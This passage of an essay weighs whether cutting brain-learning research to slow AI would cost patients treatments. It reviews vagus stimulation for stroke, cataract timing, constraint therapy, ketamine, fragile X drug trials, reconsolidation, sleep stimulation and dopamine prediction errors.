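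Some signal therefore had to mark the experiences that mattered. Merzenich's student Michael Kilgard suspected that it came from the nucleus basalis, a cluster of cells at the base of the forebrain that releases the chemical acetylcholine across the cortex. For his doctoral thesis, *Nucleus basalis activity enables spatial and temporal plasticity in rat auditory cortex* (1998), he implanted a stimulating electrode there in 21 rats. The rats then heard a tone together with a brief pulse of stimulation, 300 to 500 times a day for 20 to 25 days. They had no task and no reward, and the pulses didn't wake them if they were asleep.

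Afterwards he recorded from up to 110 places in each rat's auditory cortex. In one rat that had heard 9 kHz tones, 20 of these responded best to frequencies near 9 kHz, compared with six in a similar untreated rat. Other tones that he played just as often, but without stimulation, had no measurable effect. Pairing tones with stimulation did not enlarge the map in two rats whose acetylcholine-releasing cells he had destroyed with a toxin. Kilgard and Merzenich published the main results in *Science* in March 1998, in *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, and proposed that the nucleus basalis helps to instruct the cortex.

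A funder screening for AI risk would have found this application easy to refuse. Kilgard wanted to discover the rules that relate experience to changes in the cortex, and found some. When he paired stimulation with a rapid train of tones at one pitch, neurons became less selective, responding to a range of 1.46 octaves on average instead of 1.02. When he used two widely separated pitches, the range narrowed to 0.70 octaves. His thesis mentions recovery from brain damage in passing, and only its last sentence suggests that the method might be used to study treatments for brain disorders.

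The two scientists did see a practical use, and in *System for stimulating brain plasticity*, Kilgard and Merzenich (2001) patented the idea of releasing acetylcholine in a person's brain during learning. But the patent's summary calls the user a "learner", and a funder reading it in 2001 would have had little reason to predict a stroke treatment.

### From the nucleus basalis to the vagus nerve

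According to *Electrical Stimulation of the Ear, Head, Cranial Nerve, or Cortex*, a review of treatments for tinnitus (a persistent sound, often ringing, with no outside source), the rat experiments gave researchers the idea of treating it by pairing sounds with stimulation. An electrode deep in the brain was too invasive for widespread use. When Navzer Engineer and his colleagues tried the pairing in 2011 in rats with hearing damage, they instead stimulated the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem through the neck to the abdomen. Surgeons can reach it in the neck and were already implanting vagus nerve stimulators to treat epilepsy.

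Signals from the vagus nerve pass through the brainstem to the nucleus basalis and to the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline across the cortex. *Targeted Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Rehabilitation After Stroke* (Engineer, Kimberley and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that stimulated the nerve during sounds or movements. Pairing a tone with stimulation enlarged that tone's part of the map, and pairing a forelimb movement with stimulation enlarged that movement's part of the motor cortex. In later experiments, rats with strokes regained more strength and speed if they received stimulation during forelimb training than if they had the same training without it. The treatment also worked in old rats and when it began seven weeks after the stroke.

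Stimulation was less effective when it didn't coincide with the training, and six times as many pulses in rapid succession led to less recovery. Several of the review's authors worked for MicroTransponder, the company that makes the device, so independent replication would be especially useful.

Two small trials in people gave encouraging but uncertain results. The larger trial had 20 participants, and only the treated group had surgery, so the improvement might have been partly a placebo effect. In the other trial, all 17 participants had a device implanted. After six weeks, the treated group had gained 7.6 points on a test of arm function and the control group 5.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

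*Vagus Nerve Stimulation Paired with Rehabilitation for Upper Limb Motor Function* (Dawson, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a much better test, called VNS-REHAB. The trial enrolled 108 people in Britain and the United States who had had strokes between nine months and ten years earlier. Surgeons implanted the device in all of them. Participants attended 18 therapy sessions over six weeks and made more than 300 arm movements in each. As the patient moved, a therapist triggered a half-second pulse from the device, which was set to zero current in the control group. None of the patients, therapists or people scoring the results knew who was in which group.

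The treated group gained an average of 5.0 points on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer arm scale, and the control group gained 2.4. Ninety days after the clinic sessions ended, 47% of the treated group had improved by at least six points, the trial's standard for a meaningful response, compared with 24% of controls, or about one extra responder for every four people treated. The average advantage of 2.6 points is modest, and MicroTransponder paid for the trial. But the blinding seems to have worked, since 18% of each group believed they were getting real stimulation.

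The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the device on 27 August 2021 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Approves Stroke Rehabilitation System*, 2021). *Long-Term Outcomes of Vagus Nerve Stimulation Paired With Upper Extremity Rehabilitation* (VNS-REHAB Trial Group, 2025) reports that the 74 participants who completed a year of follow-up were still, on average, 5.23 points above where they had started. By then the controls had also received real stimulation, so there was no untreated comparison group, and nearly a third of the original participants were missing. Teresa Kimberley, one of the trial's authors, told the MGH Institute of Health Professions that patients from an earlier pilot had kept or extended their gains for up to three years (*Findings by Dr. Teresa Kimberley affirm "watershed moment"*). *Study protocol for the Vivistim GRASP registry* describes a plan to collect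 results from patients treated outside trials.

If funders had banned research on cortical learning in the early 1990s, they would probably have prevented this treatment or delayed it by many years, because the idea of timing each pulse to a movement came from the experiments on cortical maps. Refusing only Kilgard's project might have made little difference. *Beyond traditional approaches to understanding the functional role of neuromodulators* describes earlier experiments in which Norman Weinberger and others retuned single neurons by pairing tones with nucleus basalis stimulation. A ban would have stopped those experiments too. Somebody might still have tried vagus stimulation during stroke therapy eventually, because researchers also found that it could improve memory in animals, and patients with epilepsy already had the implants.

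### Kittens' eyes and children's cataracts

In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported the effects of sewing one eye of a newborn kitten shut for its first few months. When they opened the eye, it was nearly normal, but hardly any neurons in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kitten was almost blind in that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for even longer had no such effect. By 1970 they had narrowed down the critical period, when experience can change the cortex in this way. In kittens it began around the fourth week, was most intense for the next few weeks and ended at about three months.

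A baby born with a dense cataract has much the same problem as the kitten, because the cloudy lens keeps clear images from reaching the cortex. Surgeons had often waited to operate, and many considered a cataract in only one eye hopeless. The kitten experiments gave them a reason to operate early. In 1981 an American team described good vision in children who had surgery for a cataract in one eye within weeks of birth, followed by a contact lens and patching of the good eye. Eileen Birch and David Stager found in 1996 that such children had the best results when they had surgery by about six weeks of age.

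The experiments had less influence on the basic treatment for amblyopia, poor vision that develops because the brain neglects one eye. Doctors were already covering the stronger eye in the 18th century. The critical period explained why patching worked better in young children and strengthened the case for testing their eyesight early. It also made some doctors too pessimistic about treating older children. In a large American trial published in 2005, 53% of children aged 7 to 12 improved with glasses, patching and eye drops, compared with 25% of those given only glasses.

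A ban might have delayed early cataract surgery rather than prevented it. Doctors had known for decades that people who had cataracts removed late in childhood often still saw badly, and they could have learned that timing mattered by keeping careful records of age at surgery. But those records would have taken a long time to accumulate, especially while surgeons believed that operating early on one eye was pointless. The kitten experiments showed that the damage was in the cortex and that it happened early. If doctors had learned this even ten years later, many children would have lost much of their sight in one eye.

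### Monkeys that stopped using an arm

Edward Taub's work is a weaker example, although people often describe it as a story about cortical plasticity. From the 1950s he studied monkeys after surgeons had cut the sensory nerves from one arm (deafferentation). The monkeys could still move the arm but couldn't feel it, and they stopped using it. When Taub restrained the good arm, they began to use the numb one again, and if the restraint stayed on long enough, they kept using the numb arm after he took the restraint off. He concluded that the monkeys had learned not to use the arm because their early attempts after surgery had failed, and had never discovered that they could later do better.

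Taub thought some stroke patients might have learned the same thing. In constraint-induced movement therapy, patients wear a mitt on the good hand most of the day and practise intensively with the weak one. He published a small controlled study in 1993. The EXCITE trial, led by Steven Wolf and published in 2006, tested two weeks of the therapy in 222 people who had had a stroke three to nine months earlier. A year later, the average time on a set of arm tasks had fallen from 19.3 seconds to 9.3 in treated patients and from 24.0 seconds to 17.7 in patients who received usual care.

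Merzenich's group had shown in monkeys that heavy use of a body part enlarges its area of the cortex. In *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*, Taub and his colleagues recall that this finding became relevant while the first therapy experiments were under way. The treatment greatly increased use of the weak arm, so it seemed plausible that it worked partly by reorganising the cortex. They had considered similar explanations earlier, and in 1980 Taub won an NIH grant to study whether nerve fibres sprout in the spinal cord and brain after sensory loss. But the therapy itself came from observing monkeys' behaviour. A ban on cortical learning research would probably have spared those experiments, and the main loss would have been an explanation of why the therapy worked.

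### Ketamine's effect came before the explanation

Doctors have used ketamine as an anaesthetic since around 1970. In 2000 a team at Yale reported giving a low dose to seven people with depression, whose symptoms improved within three days. Ordinary antidepressants usually take weeks. In a 2006 trial of 18 patients, most responded within a day. The FDA approved esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, for depression in 2019.

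The explanation based on plasticity became prominent in 2010, when Ronald Duman's laboratory at Yale found that ketamine quickly increased the number of synapses in rats' prefrontal cortex. But in a 2019 study of stressed mice, behaviour improved before new spines (the tiny projections where most excitatory synapses form) appeared. When the researchers removed those spines, the improvement didn't last. Plasticity may therefore sustain the benefit without starting it.

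Plasticity research contributed a clue to ketamine's use for depression before the Yale trial. In 1990 Ramon Trullas and Phil Skolnick found that drugs that block the same receptor as ketamine had antidepressant-like effects in mice. They tested these drugs partly because inescapable stress interferes with long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, in the hippocampus. But doctors already had ketamine, and there were other reasons to suspect that the brain chemical it acts on was involved in depression, so a ban would probably not have kept the drug from patients with depression for long.

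### Did any of these treatments need the rule?

The four treatments compare as follows. "Key experiment" means the work people usually credit, and treatment dates mark a convincing clinical result or approval.

| Treatment | Key experiment | Treatment established | Would a ban have stopped it? | What doctors needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired vagus stimulation | Rats hearing tones, 1998 | US approval, 2021 (23 years) | Probably, or delayed it by many years | A well-timed chemical signal helps the cortex change |
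| Early surgery for cataract in one eye | Kittens with one eye closed, 1963 | Good results in infants, 1981 (18 years) | Probably only delayed it | Visual cortex needs input early in life |
| Constraint-induced therapy | Monkeys without feeling in one arm, by 1963 | EXCITE trial, 2006 (43 years) | Probably not | An animal can learn not to use a limb and can unlearn it |
| Ketamine for depression | Trial in patients, 2000 | Esketamine approval, 2019 (19 years) | Probably not | The drug relieves symptoms |

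None of the four treatments required anyone to know the cortex's learning rule, because a patient's brain already has it. Doctors can simply improve the conditions for learning, as when an eye surgeon clears the path for images and the cortex learns to see with them. An AI developer who wanted to copy the cortex, by contrast, would have to write the rule down. This difference is the best argument that funders could separate medicine from AI risk.

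Vagus stimulation shows this especially well because it resembles a three-factor rule. The therapist presses a button to deliver the stimulation, which acts as the broadcast signal, and the patient's movement leaves a fading trace at the synapses that were active. Those synapses then change by the right amount, and nobody has to know which ones they are. Charles Liu, one of the trial's authors, told Reuters Health that combining stimulation with rehabilitation was essentially speeding up Hebbian plasticity (*Vagus nerve stimulation plus rehabilitation promising for long-term post-stroke therapy*, 2021). That idea dates from 1949, and the treatment needed no newer theory of learning.

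Scientists were still working out the mechanism when the device reached the market. *Local activation of α2 adrenergic receptors is required for vagus nerve stimulation*, a rat study published in November 2021, identified a receptor in the motor cortex that the effect depends on. It is also uncertain whether patients improve because their cortical maps get bigger. In *Cortical encoding of pitch*, researchers enlarged the area for certain pitches in rats' auditory cortex, but the rats got no better at telling those pitches apart.

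The treatment did use one detail of the rule, the length of time the trace lasts. Engineer and colleagues put this at roughly 5 to 10 seconds. Tones that came 15 seconds after vagus stimulation didn't change the auditory map. In rats with spinal cord injuries, stimulation helped recovery when it came within two seconds of a good movement, but not when it was delayed by about 25 seconds. So the line between fact and rule isn't perfectly sharp. But this detail would be of little use to an AI developer, who can already program a reward signal and a trace that fades over any chosen duration.

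The distinction is much harder to use in advance. Kilgard mapped the cortex of rats after pairing, and he used the same recordings to show that acetylcholine opens the cortex to change and to look for the rules of that change. Doctors ended up using the simple finding about acetylcholine and ignoring the subtler ones about how selective neurons became, but a funder couldn't have paid for only the simple one.

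It would also have been unsafe in 1995 to assume that medicine already had all the facts it needed. Merzenich's group had published the finger experiment in 1984, so it was well known that adult cortex changed, but the fact that made the stroke treatment possible had not yet been discovered. Supporters of a cut today would have to argue that the remaining facts of this kind are few or unimportant. The table can't support that argument, because it includes only treatments that succeeded, and experiments from the last ten years have hardly had time to produce any.

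Future treatments might also require knowing more about the learning rule than past ones did. About half of the people who received real stimulation in VNS-REHAB didn't reach the six-point standard, and there is no reliable way to choose the best dose for a particular patient. A good model of how synapses respond to repeated pulses could help with this. Researchers would also like to treat amblyopia in adults by reopening the critical period, but that may mostly require removing whatever holds plasticity back after childhood. In rats, an enzyme that breaks down the mesh of molecules around mature neurons has restored some of the visual cortex's early plasticity. If something similar worked in people, doctors could use it without knowing the rule by which synapses change during learning.

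## What has memory consolidation research given patients?

Patients have gained much less from research on memory consolidation than from research on cortical maps. Consolidation research doesn't seem to have produced an approved treatment yet, although companies and clinicians have been trying to develop one since the 1990s. They have tested drugs to help people with intellectual disability learn, tried to weaken distressing memories in people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and played sounds to older people as they slept. Several large trials failed. Other results are encouraging but come from very small groups.

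Whether the failures support a cut or weaken the case for one depends on why the treatments failed. If a treatment failed because its theory of the disease was wrong, knowing more about memory might not have saved it. If it failed because doctors didn't know enough about how memory works, that is a reason to fund more of this research.

### How a synapse holds on to a change

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported an experiment on the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. They sent short bursts of rapid electrical pulses along a bundle of nerve fibres. Afterwards a single pulse along the same fibres produced a bigger response than before, and in some animals the response stayed bigger for up to ten hours. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term potentiation, or LTP.

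The best-studied form of LTP depends on the NMDA receptor, which ketamine blocks. It is a channel on the receiving neuron, and it opens only if the sending neuron releases chemical transmitter while the receiving neuron is already active. It therefore detects joint activity, as Hebb's rule requires. Calcium flows in through the open channel and starts the reactions that strengthen the synapse.

This strengthening fades within a few hours unless the neuron makes new proteins. Strong or repeated activity raises the level of cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small messenger molecule inside the cell. cAMP activates the enzyme protein kinase A, which activates CREB, a protein that switches on the genes for these new proteins. In 1994 researchers at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested mice that lacked the main forms of CREB. The mice remembered a frightening place half an hour after their training but had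 largely forgotten it by the next day.

The chain is so old that flies and people share it. In 1976 Seymour Benzer's laboratory in California described a strain of fruit fly called *dunce* that could smell normally but had trouble learning which smell came with an electric shock. The flies turned out to lack an enzyme that breaks down cAMP. *Global and local missions of cAMP signaling in neural plasticity*, a review of this research, argues that the parts of the chain are so similar across animals that findings in flies can apply directly to people. The fly research also gave drug companies a reason to be careful about changing cAMP levels, because *dunce* flies had too much cAMP and another strain that learned badly, *rutabaga*, had too little.

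Little of this would help an AI engineer. When a program changes the strength of a connection, it stores a number that persists until the program changes it again. A neuron has to maintain the change with molecules that wear out, and the cAMP chain is part of how it does so. Understanding the chain doesn't show which synapses should change.

At least one finding is an exception. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris found that a weak change at one synapse, which would normally fade, could last if other synapses on the same neuron were strongly stimulated at about the same time. The strong stimulation apparently supplied proteins that the weak synapse could use. An ordinary event might therefore stay in memory because something important happened shortly before or after it. This is a rule for choosing which memories to keep, and an engineer could easily program it without simulating the chemistry.

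### Raising cAMP in fragile X syndrome

A drug that blocks the enzyme missing in *dunce* flies should keep cAMP levels high for longer and might help memories last. People have a family of four such enzymes, called PDE4. An early drug against them, rolipram, improved memory in mice, but *Phosphodiesterase 4 Inhibition in Neuropsychiatric Disorders Associated with Alzheimer’s Disease* says developers dropped it because useful doses were too close to those that caused nausea and vomiting. A later drug, HT-0712, went into an early trial in older people with memory problems. According to *Phosphodiesterase Inhibitors as a Therapeutic Approach to Neuroprotection and Repair*, it had no effect on their short-term memory but affected how well they recalled word lists later, as the theory predicts.

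Tetra Therapeutics, a Michigan company, designed zatolmilast (BPN14770) to act on just one of the four enzymes, PDE4D. The drug fits a part of the enzyme that differs in primates, so researchers tested it in mice given a human version of the gene. *Memory enhancing effects of BPN14770, an allosteric inhibitor of phosphodiesterase-4D* reports that the drug was at least 100 times more potent in memory tests in these mice than in ordinary ones. The drug also raised cAMP in the brain and strengthened the later phase of LTP, which needs new proteins.

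The company tried the drug in fragile X syndrome, the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. People with the syndrome make little or no FMRP, a protein that controls the production of other proteins at synapses, because the gene for it is silenced. Men with fragile X have an average IQ of 40 to 50. Researchers had noticed low cAMP in patients by the 1990s, which gave the company a disease-specific reason to try raising it. In *Multiple Behavior Phenotypes of the Fragile-X Syndrome Mouse Model*, Gurney, Cogram and colleagues (2017) gave zatolmilast to mice without the fragile X gene for two weeks, and the mice's behaviour became more normal. *From Discovery to Innovative Translational Approaches in 80 Years*, a history of fragile X research, describes it as surprising that this one mouse study was enough to start trials in patients.

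The first of those trials went well. *Inhibition of phosphodiesterase-4D in adults with fragile X syndrome* (Berry-Kravis, Harnett and colleagues, 2021) reports that 30 men each took the drug for 12 weeks and a placebo for 12 weeks, in random order. The main purpose was to check safety, but the men also scored 5.3 points higher on a combined measure of vocabulary and reading while on the drug than on the placebo. Their families, who didn't know which pills the men were taking, reported better language and daily functioning on the drug. Elizabeth Berry-Kravis, who led the trial, said in *Drug boosts cognition in men with fragile X syndrome* (Landhuis, 2021) that a placebo effect on the cognitive test would be very unlikely.

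Shionogi, a Japanese drug company, had already bought Tetra in a deal that Clinical Trials Arena values at $500 million. It set up two larger trials, one in men and one in adolescent boys, each with a planned enrollment of 150, according to a company release on Business Wire. In a May 2026 letter to families, Shionogi (2026) announced that both had failed. The men's trial used the same combined measure of vocabulary and reading on which the drug had looked promising in 2021, but this time the drug didn't beat the placebo.

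Carers of the men on zatolmilast did report better language and daily functioning, which Shionogi calls a possible but not conclusive sign of benefit. The adolescent trial makes that benefit harder to believe, because its main measures were carers' ratings of the same two things, and they showed no benefit. FRAXA, a research charity run by parents, reports in *Shionogi Update on Zatolmilast Fragile X Clinical Trial Findings* (2026) that many families still think the drug works. But families in the continuing study know that their relatives are taking it, so hope could be influencing what they see. Shionogi promised another update in the second half of 2026, and it is also testing zatolmilast in Alzheimer's disease.

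### A theory with more than 50 papers behind it

The weak preparation for zatolmilast can't be the whole explanation, because another group of fragile X drugs also failed, despite far more animal evidence. These drugs came from research on long-term depression, a lasting weakening of a synapse and the opposite of LTP.

In 2002 Kimberly Huber, Mark Bear and their colleagues found that one type of long-term depression was unusually strong in mice with the fragile X mutation. A receptor called mGluR5 helps to trigger it by making the synapse produce new proteins. FMRP, which these mice lack, normally limits that production. The researchers reasoned that without FMRP, ordinary signals through mGluR5 would produce too much protein and weaken synapses too much, and that a drug that reduced the receptor's activity might correct this.

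By the time of the most recent trial, more than 20 laboratories had published over 50 papers in which drugs against the receptor mGluR5, or a genetic reduction of it, reversed fragile X symptoms in mice and flies. But three trials of two such drugs, in a total of 485 adolescents and adults, found no benefit over placebo.

Supporters of the theory could reasonably object that the patients might have been too old, that three months might have been too short, and that nobody had given the patients anything in particular to learn. *Effects of AFQ056 on language learning in fragile X syndrome* (Berry-Kravis, Abbeduto and colleagues, 2023) describes FXLEARN, a trial that addressed all three objections. It assigned 99 children aged three to six to the drug mavoglurant or a placebo for eight months. For six of those months, parents also taught the children language skills in a standard programme.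 Trained staff who didn't know which children were taking the drug scored the children's communication from video. Both groups made some progress with language, but the drug group made no more than the placebo group. Among children who began with the weakest communication skills, the placebo group did better.

In *Challenges in developing therapies in fragile X syndrome*, Neul (2024) regards this as conclusive evidence against the approach. The animals may have been a poor model of the human disease. Mice with the mutation make too much protein in their brains, whereas studies of patients have found less protein production than normal and fewer mGluR5 receptors. A drug that corrected the problem in mice could have moved patients further from normal.

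The mavoglurant trials are also a reason for caution about the families' reports on zatolmilast. *Mavoglurant in Fragile X Syndrome* covers two follow-up studies in which 267 participants knowingly took the drug, some for almost three years. Their behaviour improved steadily, even though the drug had no measurable effect in the controlled trials.

More knowledge of normal memory would probably not have rescued the mGluR5 drugs, because their developers needed to know more about fragile X in people. This casts doubt on whether basic research on memory molecules leads quickly to treatments, but it's a poor reason to cut that research because of AI risk. A cut would remove whatever chance patients have of benefiting and would keep hardly anything from AI developers.

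LTP research has had one small success. Learning that a feared thing is harmless also depends on NMDA receptors, so Michael Davis and Kerry Ressler tried D-cycloserine, an old tuberculosis drug that makes these receptors work slightly better. In their 2004 trial, 28 people with a fear of heights had two sessions of virtual reality therapy, and those who took the drug beforehand improved more. But a 2017 analysis of 21 trials with 1,047 participants found only a small advantage at the end of treatment and no clear advantage at follow-up.

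### Can doctors weaken a bad memory?

D-cycloserine is supposed to help patients form a new memory that competes with the frightening one. A more ambitious idea is to weaken the frightening memory itself.

In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported that recalling a consolidated memory could make it fragile again. Neuroscientists had thought that memories stayed stable after consolidation. The researchers taught rats that a tone meant a shock. A day later they played the tone and then injected the amygdala, a region important for fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. When the rats next heard the tone, they showed much less fear. The drug had no such effect if the researchers didn't play the tone first, or if they waited six hours after it. The rats apparently had to store the memory again after recalling it, and the drug had interfered. Neuroscientists call this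 second round of storage reconsolidation.

Propranolol, a common blood-pressure tablet, dampens the effects of noradrenaline, which helps to strengthen emotional memories. In 2009 Merel Kindt and her colleagues in Amsterdam taught 60 healthy volunteers to expect a shock with a picture of a spider. Volunteers who took propranolol before seeing the picture again no longer startled at it the next day, though they still remembered that it had been paired with shocks. A similar result would be close to ideal for someone with PTSD.

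The best-known trial in patients, led by Alain Brunet in Montreal and published in 2018, had 60 participants with long-standing PTSD. They took propranolol or a placebo once a week for six weeks, each time waiting 90 minutes before going over a written account of their trauma. By the end, the propranolol group's score on a standard clinical interview was 11.5 points better than the placebo group's. The placebo group also improved considerably, perhaps because going over the trauma works as a form of exposure therapy. Because no group took propranolol without recalling the trauma, the trial couldn't establish whether the drug had interfered with reconsolidation or just kept patients calm enough to benefit from the sessions.

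Other trials have been disappointing. In 2015 an American team published three small studies, one of them with propranolol, and none found the expected effect. A French trial of 66 patients, published in 2021, used six weekly sessions much like Brunet's. Patients improved by similar amounts with and without propranolol, although those with severe symptoms seemed to keep improving for longer after taking it.

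The animal evidence has also weakened. In 2021, Laura Luyten, Tom Beckers and their colleagues at KU Leuven reported seven experiments in rats that had learned to fear a tone. Four used propranolol, and the other three used drugs that interfere with protein production. None of the drugs reduced the rats' fear at a later test, though the researchers confirmed that the doses were active in other ways. They gave the drugs by ordinary injection rather than directly into the amygdala, so the results don't directly contradict Nader's, but a treatment for patients would have to work without an injection into the brain.

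Defenders of reconsolidation therapy think that a reminder makes a memory changeable only under certain conditions. In a 2013 experiment, Kindt's group found that propranolol changed the memory only if something in the reminder surprised the volunteer. Such conditions are plausible, since memory would be unreliable if every use rewrote it. But researchers have no independent way to tell whether a reminder has made a memory changeable, so they can explain any failed trial by saying that the reminder hadn't done so.

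Unlike the fragile X failures, these failures might therefore be due to ignorance about memory. A therapist would need to know when the brain revises an old memory and when it stores a new one beside it. An AI developer who wanted a machine to learn continuously would like to know the same thing, because the machine would face that choice whenever new information contradicted what it had learned.

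### Stimulating the brain during sleep

Sleep treatments are the ones most closely related to the theory of how memories move from the hippocampus to the cortex. Slow waves occur in deep sleep, when large numbers of cortical neurons fall silent and then become active together about once a second. Spindles are bursts of faster activity, about 12 to 15 cycles a second, lasting about a second and involving the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Ripples are much faster and briefer, and occur in the hippocampus when it replays an experience.

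The three often line up, with a ripple inside a spindle and the spindle in the active part of a slow wave. According to the usual theory, this timing lets the cortex receive the replayed experience just when it is ready to change. If so, a device that improved the timing should improve memory.

In 2013 Hong-Viet Ngo, Jan Born and their colleagues in Germany played soft clicks to 11 sleeping young adults as each slow wave approached its active phase. The slow waves grew, spindles increased, and the volunteers remembered more word pairs in the morning. Clicks that were out of step with the slow waves didn't help.

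Maya Geva-Sagiv, Itzhak Fried, Yuval Nir and their colleagues published a more direct test in 2023, with 18 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In the evening, the patients learned pairs of pictures, each showing a celebrity and an animal. While they slept, a computer tracked slow waves near the hippocampus and delivered brief electrical pulses to the prefrontal cortex. When the pulses coincided with the active phase of the slow waves, spindles increased and ripples lined up better with the cortex's rhythms. Patients who received these timed pulses recognised pictures more accurately after a night of stimulation than after an undisturbed night. The same pulses without this timing didn't help, and sometimes made recognition worse.

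This is good evidence that timing matters for consolidation in people, although the memory comparison involved fewer than 18 patients because some received the badly timed pulses. Few people would have brain surgery for a small improvement in their memory for pictures, so the stimulation is a long way from being a treatment.

Sound is more practical, but results in the people who most need help are mixed. In a 2017 study at Northwestern University, 13 adults aged 60 to 84 remembered words better after a night of timed sound than after a night without it. When the team tried one night of sound in nine people with mild cognitive impairment, often an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, their memory didn't improve on average. In 2019 a group in New York found that sound increased slow waves and spindles in healthy volunteers without improving their memory. A headband that reliably enlarges slow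 waves therefore may not treat forgetting.

Researchers have tried to improve PTSD treatment by strengthening patients' memory of therapy during sleep. In a Dutch study published in 2024, 33 patients had a session of eye-movement therapy, recalling their trauma while following a moving light and hearing clicks. That night, the researchers replayed the clicks to about half of them during deep sleep, timed to their slow brain waves. The clearest benefit was that these patients later avoided reminders of the trauma less. The result is promising but preliminary, because the study was small and tested only one night of treatment.

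### Where would a cut do the least medical harm?

Developing a treatment that raises cAMP requires almost no knowledge of the brain's learning algorithm. Zatolmilast, one such drug, was meant to make synaptic changes last longer, whatever those changes were. A funder worried about AI could leave this research alone, but a careless cut would quite likely include it. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *Our Portfolio* says the foundation supports the drug because it may help the brain form and consolidate long-term memories, so a search of grant applications for the word "consolidate" would find this research.

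Reconsolidation therapy relies a little more on knowledge of how the brain learns. The tablet acts on the brain's chemistry, but the therapist also has to choose a reminder that will make the brain revise the memory. Research into what triggers that revision might rescue the treatment and might also give AI developers a useful idea, so funders would find it hard to support only the medical half of the work.

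Sleep stimulation uses more of the consolidation research than other treatments do, but doctors need only part of the algorithm for it. The devices tested so far have to detect the active phase of a slow wave, which takes only a few electrodes on the scalp. Their builders don't need to know why the hippocampus replays one experience and not another, or how the cortex absorbs it without damaging older memories. Some sleep treatments may even work without affecting replay. One reason to try them in Alzheimer's disease is that deep sleep seems to help the brain clear amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, and a device could be useful for that alone.

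Funders would therefore do the least harm to medicine by cutting studies of how healthy animals select experiences for replay and how the cortex combines those experiences with existing knowledge. No treatment in use depends on these findings, which are also the ones AI developers could most easily use.

Patients would still lose something if funders cut this research. The Dutch study used clicks to try to influence which memory the brain replayed, and a reliable version would have to strengthen the memory of therapy without strengthening the memory of the trauma. Knowing how the brain selects memories could be essential for that. It's also early to judge the field by its lack of treatments. Regulators approved the stroke device 23 years after Kilgard's experiments in rats, and only 13 years have passed since Ngo played clicks to sleeping volunteers.

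## Would disease research uncover the learning algorithms anyway?

If a funder stopped paying for studies designed to find out how healthy brains learn, but kept paying for research on epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and paralysis, the remaining research would still reveal some of how the brain learns. Surgeons who treat these conditions put electrodes into living brains and sometimes remove brain tissue, and scientists studying a disease often learn something about the healthy brain too. If this work revealed enough of the learning algorithm, the cut would deprive patients of treatments while keeping very little from AI developers.

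Leakage has a long history, because several of the most famous discoveries about learning began with a disease.

### The man who couldn't form new memories

In 1953 William Scoville, a surgeon in Connecticut, operated on a 27-year-old man whose epileptic seizures left him unable to work. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. He had done similar operations on people with severe psychosis and, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, had noticed that two of them who also had epilepsy had fewer seizures afterwards.

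The seizures became less disabling, but the patient, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes, but forgot it as soon as something distracted him. Half an hour after eating lunch, he couldn't remember having eaten. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation, though older ones seemed intact.

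*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957), written partly as a warning to other surgeons, compared H.M. with nine other surgical patients. All eight people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides had trouble with recent memory. The other two, one of whom had lost the hippocampus on only one side, had no lasting memory trouble.

It also changed the science of memory. Most scientists had thought that memory was spread widely through the brain, as *A little history goes a long way* recounts. In 1962 Milner reported that H.M. improved over three days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. The brain therefore had at least two ways of learning, and since H.M. kept his old memories, the hippocampus couldn't be the only place that stored them. The theory of complementary learning systems starts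 from facts like these. According to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, H.M.'s case may also have influenced an early mathematical theory of the hippocampus, which David Marr published in 1971.

Scoville and Milner's paper lists no research funder, and the operation it describes was an attempt at treatment, so cutting basic research couldn't have prevented the operation. The case gave theorists the outline of a learning system that engineers have since partly copied in programs that replay past experience.

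But the outline contained nothing about how a synapse changes. Scoville and Milner couldn't be sure how much of the memory loss was due to the hippocampus, because the surgeon had always removed it together with neighbouring tissue. They wanted animal experiments to settle this. Early attempts to reproduce H.M.'s condition in monkeys and rats mostly failed, and researchers needed years to find tests that measured the right kind of memory. The evidence for replay later came from electrodes in healthy rats.

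### From Parkinson's disease to prediction errors

People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine-producing neurons and have trouble moving. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz wanted to know what these neurons do during movement. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) describes how he recorded from them as a monkey reached into a small box for a treat. The neurons responded mainly to the food and to signals that food was coming, rather than to the movement.

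In later experiments, monkeys received drops of fruit juice after seeing a particular pattern. At first the dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Once a monkey had learned what the pattern meant, the neurons responded to the pattern instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their activity fell below normal at the moment it should have arrived.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Their explanation used a formula from computer science, the temporal-difference error:

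δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) is the future reward that the learner expects at step t, and V(t+1) is what it expects one step later. It receives the reward r(t) in between. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner corrects V(t) by adding a fraction of the error δ(t).

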